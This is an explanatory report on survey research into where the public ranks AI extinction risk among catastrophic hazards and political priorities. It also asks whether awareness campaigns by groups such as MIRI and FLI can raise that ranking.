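# How the public ranks AI risk against other catastrophic hazards, and whether awareness campaigns can change the ranking

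## What does it mean to rank a risk, and what do awareness campaigns assume?

In survey research on risk ranking, members of the public order dangers by some criterion, such as how many people each danger kills or how much government should spend to reduce it. Researchers have asked people to compare dangers including bicycle accidents, tornadoes, terrorism and nuclear war. Artificial intelligence (AI) now appears on such lists because several prominent scientists regard it as a catastrophic hazard, one that could kill a very large number of people or end humanity. The gravest warnings concern superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task and that people might be unable to control.

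Writers, scientists and campaign groups have tried for more than a decade to make the public understand the danger from AI, mostly in the hope that governments will then act on it. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman points out that such efforts assume voters would give a problem higher priority if they understood how much damage it could do. His example for AI is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which he lists beside efforts to raise awareness of climate change, opioids and pandemics. He sees the same assumption in writers who try to calm fears of terrorism or nuclear power, since they expect voters to care less once they learn how small the toll is. Friedman doubts the assumption because, in his survey, spending priorities followed people's judgements about victims and about government's duty more closely than their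 beliefs about harm.

### Four measures that polls often blur

Headlines about what the public "fears" or "cares about" can be based on any of four different measurements. Perceived harm is how much damage people believe a risk causes or could cause. Worry is how anxious people say the risk makes them. Policy priority is how much people want government to spend or do about one risk when it competes with others. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind as important.

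Ruth, an invented respondent, shows how much these can differ. She drives a school bus in Ohio and has read a fair amount about AI.

| Measure | Question | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived harm | Which could kill more people over the next fifty years, AI or road accidents? | AI |
| Worry | How much do you worry about AI in daily life? | Hardly at all |
| Policy priority | Should government spend an extra $1 billion on AI safety or on preventing child abuse? | Preventing child abuse |
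| Salience | What is the most important problem facing the country? | The cost of health care |

Ruth's answers are coherent. She rarely worries about AI because she can do nothing about it in her daily life. She would spend the money on children because they cannot protect themselves, and she thinks AI companies should pay to make their own products safe. If a campaigner persuaded her that AI is twice as dangerous as she had thought, all of those reasons would still hold.

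Real polls show the same kind of gap. Friedman notes that about half of Americans consistently tell pollsters they are very or somewhat worried about a terrorist killing someone in their family. Yet most Americans consider an attack unlikely in the short run, and terrorism usually ranks low when pollsters ask for the country's most important problems. The gap can also run the other way. A voter who knows that assault rifles cause roughly 100 to 200 deaths a year in the United States may still want them banned because those deaths seem especially odious.

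The ranking of AI risk may also depend on the period a question covers. Friedman asked which risks caused more harm to Americans in the previous year, and asked separately about harm in a particularly disastrous year and about which risks were likely to get worse. The three answers would probably agree for heart disease, but they would differ greatly for someone who thinks AI killed almost nobody last year and could kill everybody in twenty years. A low score for AI on "harm" may therefore mean little without the wording of the question.

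### What each question format can show

The simplest format asks people whether they agree with a single statement. Large majorities are easy to get this way, because nothing competes with the statement and some respondents will agree with almost anything an interviewer reads out. Offering two opposing statements reduces this tendency to agree. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, used such pairs in a February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely US voters. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (FLI, 2026) reports that 83% agreed with the most popular principle, "Humanity must remain in control of AI". This result shows which way opinion leans, but not what those voters would give up to keep humanity in control, because they didn't have to weigh AI against other demands on their money or attention.

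Rating scales also measure how worried people are, with answers such as "not at all", "somewhat" or "very", and pollsters can repeat the question to track changes over the years. But respondents can avoid choosing between dangers by giving them all the top rating, and two people who are equally worried may pick different answers.

Asking people to pick up to three problems from a list forces a choice, though a crude one. If every respondent considered AI the fourth most serious problem in the country, AI would score zero. The list also reminds people of issues they might never have mentioned. An open-ended question ("What is the most important problem facing the country?") removes that prompt, so it is the usual measure of salience. An issue can score low on this measure even when many people hold firm views on it that they would express if asked.

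Friedman used pairwise comparison. He showed 3,000 Americans two risks at a time, drawn at random from a list of 100, and asked which one exceeded the other on a single quality, such as harm or the federal spending it deserved. Each person made 60 of these choices. A risk's score is the share of its comparisons that it won:

score = comparisons won ÷ comparisons in which the risk appeared

A risk that won 300 of 400 comparisons would score 0.75, and the average over all 100 risks has to be 0.50. The method is useful because nobody can call everything a top priority. But the researcher learns little about any one person, since someone who ranks terrorism above climate change has disclosed nothing about the other 98 risks. The scores are also relative, so if the public feared every danger twice as much, none of them would change. They are less exact than a numbered list suggests, because each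 risk appeared only about 400 times per quality. That gives a margin of error of around five percentage points near the middle of the scale, enough to move a risk there by roughly ten places.

A campaigner who wants government to treat AI like nuclear war is making a claim about how AI ranks against other risks. Only survey questions that make people weigh AI against other hazards can test whether the public agrees.

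### The chain from awareness to action

Spelled out, the assumption behind awareness campaigns has five steps:

1. People learn how large the danger could be.
2. They believe it.
3. They worry.
4. They give the danger higher priority than before, at the expense of something else.
5. They press government to act.

*Effective AI Outreach*, campaigner Noah Wilson's case for building a mass movement, states nearly the whole sequence. Wilson argues that public concern drives government action, citing the movements against nuclear weapons and climate change. He concludes from conversations with friends and family that people doubt the risks of AI because they do not understand them. On that view, a campaign's main task is to explain the risks, but each step in the sequence can fail separately.

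People may never take in a campaign's message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters of 2023 and the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. Searches are a weak proxy for attention, since a person can hear a warning on television and not look it up, but the figures do not suggest that the public wanted to know more. Those who hear the warning may still not believe it, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of grasping exponential growth and the lack of anything in ordinary experience that resembles an AI takeover. Distrust of the messenger may matter as well. In Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, CJ the X, a mentor at a training camp for online creators, says that the people warning about AI are too close to Silicon Valley and use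 AI more than anyone.

People can believe in a risk without worrying about it. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 22% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, while fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI in everyday life. He argues that at least 22% should be worrying a lot, and thinks the gap shows that people don't appreciate what superintelligence implies. He may be right, but people may just not think day to day about a danger that is decades away and that they can't influence. The two questions also covered very different stretches of time. Trippenbach and colleagues offer another explanation, that people push away reminders of their own death.

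Worry about a risk also doesn't settle what government should do first. A frightened voter may think that nothing useful can be done, or that the job belongs to someone else. Even a voter who puts AI near the top may never write to a legislator or vote differently because of it. This gap between opinion and action matters to Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw on political science research to argue that elites and institutions decide policy when an issue has low salience, even if the polls are lopsided.

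People can also skip steps. Ruth might want strict rules for AI because a chatbot harmed a child she knows, without having formed a view about extinction.

### The main AI campaigns and their stated aims

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a book of argument with no advertising campaign, but the Center for AI Safety's *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* credits it with launching modern concern about AI safety. The effort to reach a mass audience came later. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, FLI published an open letter asking AI developers to pause their most advanced work for six months.

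The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, followed on 30 May with a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center gave modest aims: to open up discussion, and to make it common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, also had government in mind. "Pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", he said in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), arguing that it was not too early to build institutions for AI. The sentence is about policy priority, but the headline of the press release compares the size of the risk with that of nuclear war. The Center gave no argument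 for moving from one to the other, a step that Friedman questions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which spent most of two decades on technical research, has made the boldest bet on awareness. Its 2024 communications strategy sets out the objective of convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. It believes policymakers will pass strong enough laws "if and only if they come to understand this central truth", that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI also wanted to reach the general public because elected politicians like to please their constituents. Its main product was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September 2025, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote to persuade enough people, in and out of power, that the danger from AI is serious. That December, MIRI (2025) considered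 it too early to judge the book's impact with confidence and was still looking for someone to measure which arguments worked.

Campaigning increased in 2026. To alert policymakers and the public, MIRI (2026) urged supporters to fill cinemas for *The AI Doc*, a documentary released in March. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up (MediaPost, *AI Developers Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry*, 2026). ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* tells visitors that top experts consider the extinction risk "on par with nuclear war" and asks them to support a ban on superintelligence.

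In November MIRI launched *Do not accept*, a film and website about terms and conditions that AI companies have supposedly imposed on everyone. One term is that the companies' work "will very likely kill everyone", and visitors can add their names to refuse. According to *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI's chief executive wanted people to see what the companies were signing them up for and say no. The poster doubted that the campaign would work on newcomers, because the film stirs feeling about human extinction without explaining how superintelligence would cause it. If so, the campaign fails at the second step, belief. For people already convinced, MIRI supplies the last step by asking them to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others do the same.

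### Extinction or everyday harms

Some campaigners argue that warnings about jobs and children will mobilise more people than warnings about the end of humanity. Trippenbach, of the Seismic Foundation, makes this argument with colleagues there and at two other organisations, and the group supports it with its own message test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the foundation as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The campaigners take extinction seriously, but they plan to raise AI's salience by linking it to problems people already care about, and so create demand for rules that would also reduce the catastrophic risks.

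FLI has moved in this direction. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced its "Protect What's Human" advertisements in February, with a budget of up to $8 million and a start in five states. The advertisements are about work, family and childhood. FLI assumes that voters of both parties already support regulation, so the campaign does little to change beliefs about the size of the danger. It is meant to rally people and show how much their politicians disagree with them.

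MIRI's strategists considered advice to soften the message and rejected it. They expect legislators to reduce any ordinary proposal to a weak compromise, and they think only the full warning can motivate measures as drastic as a worldwide halt. The disagreement is largely about what one wants government to do. Voters angry about lost jobs might be content with retraining schemes and limits on chatbots for children, which would be a success for some campaigns but close to worthless for MIRI. FLI and its allies are trying to combine everyday concerns with a drastic demand. Their declaration of principles, published in March 2026 and also circulated as Stop the Race to Replace Humans' petition *Say No To Reckless AI*, opens with people losing their roles as caregivers and companions, then demands a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built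 safely. The number of signatures doesn't show whether people who sign for the sake of the caregivers would also put the prohibition ahead of other things they want from government.

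## Where does the public place AI among threats to humanity?

When Americans or Britons choose the likeliest causes of human extinction from a list, AI usually ranks in the middle, below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics and close to asteroids and earthquakes. Yet when pollsters ask about AI on its own, large majorities say it could threaten humanity. Much of that gap comes from the format of the question. Nearly all the surveys measure how likely or worrying people find a threat, and none requires respondents to divide a budget between AI and nuclear war.

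### Recent American lists

In mid-August, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 US adult citizens to choose up to three "most likely" causes of human extinction from a list of eleven. YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), a survey mainly about religious belief, asked another 1,101 the same question in late September. The table leaves out the least popular answers.

| Possible cause | All, August | All, September | Democrats, August | Republicans, August |
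|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 51% | 56% | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% | 35% | 56% | 12% |
| Pandemic | 26% | 26% | 35% | 19% |
| Meteor or asteroid | 22% | 25% | 19% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Volcano or tsunami | 15% | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| Religious apocalypse | 12% | 14% | 5% | 19% |
| The bees dying out | 11% | 7% | 11% | 13% |

AI ranked fifth in August and seventh in September, but the drop is less significant than it looks, because several other causes are within a few points of AI and chance alone can produce a difference of nearly four points between two samples of this size. The September respondents had also answered questions about God, the Bible and a prophecy that the Rapture would arrive that week, which may have led a few of them to choose a religious cause.

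AI's poor result can't be due only to the three famous dangers filling everyone's three choices. The August percentages add up to about 208, so the people who gave an answer named 2.3 causes on average. Many had a choice left and did not use it for AI.

AI's middling position is also an average across two parties that rank the threats rather differently. Democrats put climate change level with nuclear war, while Republicans put it near the bottom, below AI. The sample included only 286 Republicans, so the order of their lower choices is rough, but the 44-point party gap on climate change is far too large to be due to chance. The parties differ much less on AI, and age matters somewhat more than party, with 21% of adults under 30 picking AI, against 11% of those aged 65 and over.

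The figure was much lower in Ipsos' 2026 poll, *World War III is Americans' new top apocalyptic worry*, in which only 2% of Americans named "killer robots" as their chief worry. Economic collapse came first, followed by World War III and the collapse of US democracy. The poll was taken in an unusual week. President Trump had threatened to end an entire civilisation shortly before the interviews began, and a temporary ceasefire followed while they were under way.

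The 2% is hard to compare with YouGov's 16% because Ipsos reported each respondent's chief worry, from a list that included national disasters nobody would expect to end the species. The label matters too, since someone who fears superintelligence may not recognise that fear in the phrase "killer robots". The options offered also affect the answers. Ipsos' *Most Americans are worried about an apocalypse. But different ones* explains that adding the collapse of democracy and of the economy to the list a year earlier drew responses away from climate change and World War III.

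### The American record from 2018 to 2023

AI ranked low before most people had used a chatbot. In 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, surveyed 2,000 US adults about 15 "global risks", defined as events that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Each person rated five of the risks, chosen at random, on how likely they were within ten years and how bad they would be. According to GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, 35% expected the harmful consequences of AI to be severe or catastrophic, the lowest share for any of the 15 risks. The share was highest for weapons of mass destruction, at 69%, and was 52% for infectious disease.

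Fifteen percent of respondents chose "catastrophic" for AI, about the same as for a failure to address climate change (14%) or conflict between major countries (15%). AI's total was lower because fewer people chose the next answer down, "severe", and because 15% said they did not know. A minority already thought AI could be as destructive as all but a handful of items on the list, while many others had no settled view. On likelihood, 28% considered harm from AI more likely than not, and only synthetic biology scored lower. The wording covered damage to the economy and the environment as well as to people, so these answers are about AI harm in general, not extinction.

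In April 2023, a few weeks after the Future of Life Institute's letter, YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens to rate nine possible causes of extinction one at a time. AI ranked fifth, with 46% very or somewhat concerned about it. Nuclear weapons and world war tied for first at 66%, followed by pandemics at 53% and climate change at 52%. An act of God (42%) and an asteroid (37%) ranked below AI.

The same respondents ranked the threats differently when they judged likelihood. 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023), a radio station's write-up of the poll, gives the full list. AI drops to seventh, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely to end humanity, while an act of God climbs to third with 62% and asteroids reach 50%. Yet fewer respondents were concerned about an act of God or an asteroid than about AI. Perhaps believers worry less about an ending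 they regard as just, and perhaps people worry more about a danger that humans are creating than about an asteroid. The poll can't settle whether either explanation is right. Since the same sample produced different rankings for worry and likelihood, a campaigner could quote either one.

YouGov also found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Younger people were also more concerned, so age may explain part of this difference if they used AI more.

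Rethink Priorities (2023) used a stricter format that same month, letting its 2,444 respondents choose only one most likely cause of extinction. An estimated 4% of US adults chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war, 27% for climate change, 9% for asteroids and 8% for pandemics. The 4% figure is weak evidence that the public hardly thinks about AI extinction, although people cite it for that purpose. In the same survey, 22% thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, so at least 18% of adults took the danger seriously but chose another cause. In a discussion below the report, the survey team acknowledged that AI might have been many people's second choice.

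That discussion also includes a comparison with Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters there gave a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred, against 31% for nuclear war and 7% for climate change. The survey team rightly objected that a forecast probability differs from a share of first choices, and that a catastrophe may not cause extinction. But the order can still be compared, and forecasters ranked AI first while the public ranked it last.

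### What people name without a list

In *British public perception of existential risks* (2024), Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name, unprompted, the things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Respondents wrote their answers in three empty boxes. The researchers used a language model to sort the answers into categories, then checked the sorting by hand.

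Asked to name threats to humanity without a list to choose from, an estimated 9% of British adults would mention AI, about as many as would mention natural disasters (10%). Climate change led with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids at 25%. Climate change came first partly because the researchers counted "war" separately from "nuclear weapons". When they merged the two, 75% of people had named one or the other.

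Britons are more likely to choose AI as a threat when it appears on a list. In YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), 17% picked robots or AI from a list, nearly double the share who wrote it in unprompted a year later. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 38% picking it from the list and 58% writing it in. Elsey and Moss think that people used more of their three answers when they had to write them in, which would raise every write-in figure and makes AI's lower one more notable. They suggest that AI extinction may not occur to people until somebody mentions it, at which point they find it plausible. Alternatively, people may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a list removes that fear.

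The best approach for a campaign depends on which guess is right. If the danger from AI doesn't come to mind, repetition could help. If people are embarrassed to bring it up, hearing respectable people discuss it might help more, which is roughly what the Center for AI Safety hoped its 2023 statement would achieve.

Elsey and Moss also found that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to mention AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised the subject. They suspect this has little to do with AI. Reform voters seldom mention climate change, which leaves them with room to name another threat. The same may be true of Republicans in YouGov's American survey. In any format with a fixed number of choices, a group can appear more worried about one danger because it dismisses another.

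### Beyond Britain and the United States

Evidence from elsewhere is more limited. Elsey and Moss cite an earlier survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, in which about 11% of Dutch respondents and 7% of Americans included AI when they wrote down three possible causes of extinction.

The widest comparison comes from *Existential threats*, a report by The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures. It covers 10,659 people interviewed in August 2024 in Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the United States. Across the five countries, 76% agreed that climate change was a significant threat, 71% that pandemics were and 60% that AI was. For nuclear weapons, the summary reports a different question, whether they are a source of insecurity (58% thought so), so they can't be ranked with the other three.

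AI again ranked behind climate change and pandemics, though not by much. But "significant threat" can refer to many kinds of harm. In the same survey, 81% worried about automation destroying jobs, 80% worried about cyberattacks using AI, and 29% said they knew little or nothing about the risks of AI. Many of the 60% may have been thinking of their wages. The same caution applies to a more recent poll by the research firm Public First, which Zhang and Johnson describe in *AI becomes a top global concern*. Just over a third of the 18,000 people polled in 15 countries put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

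Some people may rate AI as dangerous because they expect the world to end anyway. The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues examined this in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026), using six pilot studies in the United States and Canada and a main study of 1,409 Americans. About a third of the Americans believed the world would end within their lifetime. According to DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), these people saw global risks as more severe than others did, feared them more and were more willing to support costly action against them. People who thought the end was in God's hands were less willing to pay for prevention.

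Billet's team grouped AI with disinformation under "technological" risks, so their results don't show where AI ranks, but they do help in interpreting the other surveys. Some of the concern that people express about AI is probably a general sense of doom that they would express about any threat an interviewer mentioned. YouGov's 2023 poll gives a small example, since one respondent in ten was concerned about all nine causes of extinction, including alien invasion. A relative ranking filters out this general concern.

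### Agreeing that AI is a priority, and choosing it

In 2023, most Americans agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, but few thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. Days after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on making AI risk a global priority, Rethink Priorities (2023) showed it to 2,407 Americans and estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Another poll that year put agreement among US voters at 70%. Weeks before the statement, 4% of Americans surveyed had picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction and 42% had picked nuclear war.

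Both results can be true. Someone who ranks nuclear war first, pandemics second and AI third can sincerely agree with the statement, but a survey that allows one choice will record only nuclear war. People can also agree without thinking the danger is likely. When Rethink Priorities asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was around 1%, although the median was 15%. Someone who answers 1% may still reasonably want governments to work on the problem, given what is at stake.

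The format also influences people's answers, because the statement groups AI with nuclear war and pandemics. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 43% of people said they were concerned about the end of the human race before the poll named any cause. Later in the poll, 46% were concerned about AI ending it. Concern about extinction from one cause can't sensibly exceed concern about extinction from all causes, so naming AI seems to have produced some of the worry.

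A quarter of Americans in that poll called aliens at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 2% chose aliens when YouGov listed them among eleven options in August 2025. Between the two formats, AI fell from 44% to 16% and nuclear war from 70% to 55%. The comparison is rough because the polls are more than two years apart and worded differently, but it suggests that Americans believe in extinction by AI much more firmly than in extinction by aliens, and a good deal less firmly than in extinction by nuclear war.

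The pattern continued after 2023. In a December 2025 YouGov survey about AI alone, 75% of Britons said they were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. In the United States, 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, while 6% put AI among their top two political issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Rethink Priorities warned in its own report that agreement with the statement might not mean support for policies that would actually make AI a comparable priority. That warning is fair and applies to every high figure of this kind. Low figures can mislead too, because the share of people who choose a danger from a list doesn't show how probable they think it is. People may choose a danger they consider unlikely if everything else on the list seems even less likely. About a third of Americans pick climate change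 as one of the most likely causes of extinction, but in a separate YouGov survey only a quarter thought it at least somewhat likely to cause extinction.

### What holds across the methods

AI ranks below both climate change and pandemics overall in surveys that put all three on the same scale, whether people rate the dangers, choose among them or write them down. It also ranks below nuclear war wherever people compare the two directly. This pattern held before and after ChatGPT's release, and this consistency makes AI's low ranking hard to attribute to any single question.

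The order of threats below the leading dangers varies. In a 2023 poll, respondents were more concerned about AI than about asteroids but rated asteroids as the more likely threat. Pandemics came third in most lists but fell behind asteroids when Rethink Priorities let respondents choose only one threat, presumably because few people think a disease would kill everyone. Republicans and Democrats would also rank the dangers quite differently.

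The percentages are even less reliable, and they can jump with the news. In January 2022, 43% of Britons picked nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine that February, YouGov found that 61% did, while the figures for other causes barely changed. AI fell further behind nuclear war in those weeks, but that doesn't mean people thought AI was less dangerous than before.

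In the British surveys, YouGov also asked whether the government should be making realistic contingency plans for each threat, and the order changed. In January 2022, pandemics ranked third as a likely cause of extinction, at 30%, but first for planning, at 84%. Nuclear war ranked first as a cause and third for planning. Some 72% wanted plans for the bees dying out, though only 16% thought it a likely cause of extinction. After two years of Covid-19, people could easily imagine what a pandemic plan would do for them, whereas a plan for nuclear war may have seemed pointless.

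In the 2023 survey, 64% of Britons wanted the government to have plans for AI, level with volcanoes and tsunamis and slightly above asteroids. Plans for nuclear threats, pandemics and climate change each had more than 80% support. Nearly four times as many people wanted the government to prepare for AI as picked it as a likely cause of extinction, but respondents could ask for every plan on the list without saying which the government should fund first.

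## Where does AI stand among all the problems people want government to address?

Few American voters name AI among the issues they most want government to address, even among those who expect AI to wipe out humanity. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and Jain, its director of political data, reported that 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. Extinction from AI seemed likely to 27% of the sample, and most of that group (25% of the sample) left AI out of their top two.

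### How few believers prioritise AI

Subtracting the 25% from the 27% leaves 2% of voters, or about 60 people in the sample, who both expected extinction and prioritised AI. The rest of the table can be calculated from the same three figures.

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Does not think it likely, or is unsure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
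| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About one believer in 14 put AI in the top two, compared with about one in 18 other voters. Because the figures are rounded, the 2% could be anything from 1% to 3%. If it was 1%, believers were less likely than other voters to prioritise AI. If it was 3%, they were nearly three times as likely to do so, though about nine in ten of them still chose two other issues.

If a campaign doubled the number of believers, and the new believers set their priorities as existing ones do, AI's 6% would rise by about half a percentage point, or by about two points on the most favourable rounding. New believers might set their priorities differently, though, because people a campaign has just persuaded may be more engaged than people who ticked "likely" in a survey.

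About two-thirds of the voters who prioritised AI didn't think extinction was likely. They presumably had jobs, children or data centres in mind, which fits the strategy of campaigners who talk about everyday harms.

Jain's headline goes too far in saying that the 25% "don't care". A voter allowed to name only two issues may rank AI third, and some of those who called extinction likely may not firmly believe it.

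### AI in the issue rankings of 2026

A week later, the polling firm Echelon Insights got a similar result when it asked 1,012 likely voters to pick the country's biggest and second-biggest issues from a list of 16. In its *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% chose AI first and another 3% chose it second. The cost of living led, with 46% choosing it first or second, followed by political corruption at 29%. AI tied with taxes and drug abuse, two points behind the environment and climate change.

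AI does no better when people answer in their own words. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. The category closest to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology", and Gallup (2026) recorded it at 1% or less in every month from January to July. In April, Napolitan News Service asked registered voters to describe the most important political issue in a few words (*Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters*, 2026). The economy led with 29%, followed by Iran with 12%, and too few people mentioned AI for it to get its own category.

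People name other catastrophic hazards just as rarely when asked these open-ended questions. Climate change, which about a third of Americans pick as a likely cause of extinction, also stayed at 1% or below in Gallup's figures, as did terrorism and disease. Many more people named the war with Iran, presumably because it was already happening. The low number of mentions of AI is therefore not good evidence that the public dismisses AI in particular.

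The most encouraging ranking for campaigners came in March from the polling firm Blue Rose Research, whose *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) put AI 29th of 39 issues but found that it had gained more importance over the past year than any other. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, AI had overtaken guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion. If so, AI ranks below climate change as a threat to humanity but above it as a political issue, although Echelon's later poll put climate change narrowly ahead.

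ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique by a technology think tank, calls the Blue Rose report a Democratic messaging document, citing the report's last slide, about the AI messages that raise support for Democrats. That is a good reason to be wary of the report's story about a "rigged" economy, but a weaker reason to doubt its ranking of AI in the bottom quarter or so of the list.

People who advise legislators seem to know that AI ranks low among voters' concerns. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterm elections, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Campaigners who hope politicians will act on AI to please voters would have to change staff's expectations as well as voters' priorities.

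### Why some polls put AI at a third

Public First's 15-country survey seems to give a different result. Just over a third of people named AI development as a top concern, which Zhang and Johnson note put AI ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. An American poll by AP-NORC on 8–12 October found almost the same share. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of the poll's 1,119 respondents named AI among the most important issues for their vote.

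Most of the gap between 6% and 35% probably comes from how many answers people could give. In the AP-NORC poll, the shares naming the economy, the cost of living, health care, the Iran war and AI add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of those five. If Ruth, the school bus driver, could give only one answer, she would name the cost of health care. With five answers, she might add AI after schools and road safety, even though her views hadn't changed.

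When respondents choose a fixed number of issues from a list, a longer list lowers the average share who pick each one. But it also prompts them to think of problems such as AI. When respondents can pick several issues from a long list, a problem that many consider fairly important can get a very high share even if few consider it the most important.

| Poll | What respondents could do | AI | Leading issue |
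|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | Choose one issue | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Echelon Insights, June | Choose two issues | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| AP-NORC, October | Name several issues | 35% | Economy, 85% |

Extra choices raised AI's share more than the shares of the leading issues, but even in October AI was far behind health care (69%) and the Iran war (64%).

Public First also asked about the next five years, which favours problems that people expect to grow. Respondents commonly mentioned worries about lost jobs, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control. Americans and Canadians were the most negative about how AI would affect society, and Nigerians were the most positive.

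Gallup's midterm survey of registered voters, taken on 1–19 October, used another format, in which people rated how important each issue was to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that half of voters called the economy extremely important and half said the same of health care. EconoTimes gives 47% for Iran and 30% for the construction of data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. The 30% is high for a subject this new, but people can object to a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without worrying about AI.

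### Preventing extinction against other social goals

Psychologists have studied the same gap for human extinction from any cause. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies conducted with online panels in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. The samples were mostly small and don't represent either country.

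In the first American survey, of 185 people, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median respondent thought the world spent 2% of its income on this and should spend 11%. Another 251 Americans then ranked eight goals by importance. Preventing extinction came sixth, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but above transport and car crashes. Participants disagreed more about extinction than about any other goal, and more than if they had ranked the goals at random. Quite a few must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

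The median American in the first survey gave extinction a 5% chance this century but said the chance would have to be 30% before prevention became the top priority. About 71% set this threshold above their own estimate. In China, the median estimate was 15% and the median threshold was 40%. People apparently consider extinction too unlikely to make preventing it the top priority. If that were the only reason, lowering the threshold should raise the priority they give it.

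Coleman and colleagues tested this on 1,000 Americans. All participants said how likely a risk that would kill everyone on Earth would have to be to become society's top priority. To make the larger stakes obvious, half of them first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But the two groups barely differed when they divided limited resources between extinction risks and five current issues, such as health care and homelessness. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

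This result is weaker than it looks. The city question reduced the share of people whose bar exceeded their own estimate from 75% to 63%, a change of only about one person in eight. If each of those people had raised the priority of extinction by a full point, the average would have risen by about 0.12, which is close to the observed difference and too small for the experiment to detect reliably. The experiment rules out a large increase in priority, but people may still give some weight to how likely they think extinction is.

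In another experiment, with 568 Americans, one group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value (how likely an outcome is multiplied by how good or bad it would be). The lesson explained that an unlikely disaster can deserve priority if it is large enough, and 85% of the trainees got at least two of three practice problems right. Their priorities were almost identical to those of the untrained group (−0.69 and −0.68). The training did lower the median estimate of the chance of extinction, which was 5% among the trained and 12% among the untrained, the opposite of what a campaigner would want. People who think harder about probabilities may become less willing to give a high number for an event they can't picture.

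Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed. But the untreated group leaned towards preventing extinction in the first experiment (0.54) and towards current issues in the second (−0.68), even though both experiments drew on the same online panel, two months apart. That difference is about twelve times as large as the effect of the city question. The wording may explain it, or participants in the first experiment may have answered differently because they had just imagined everyone on Earth dying.

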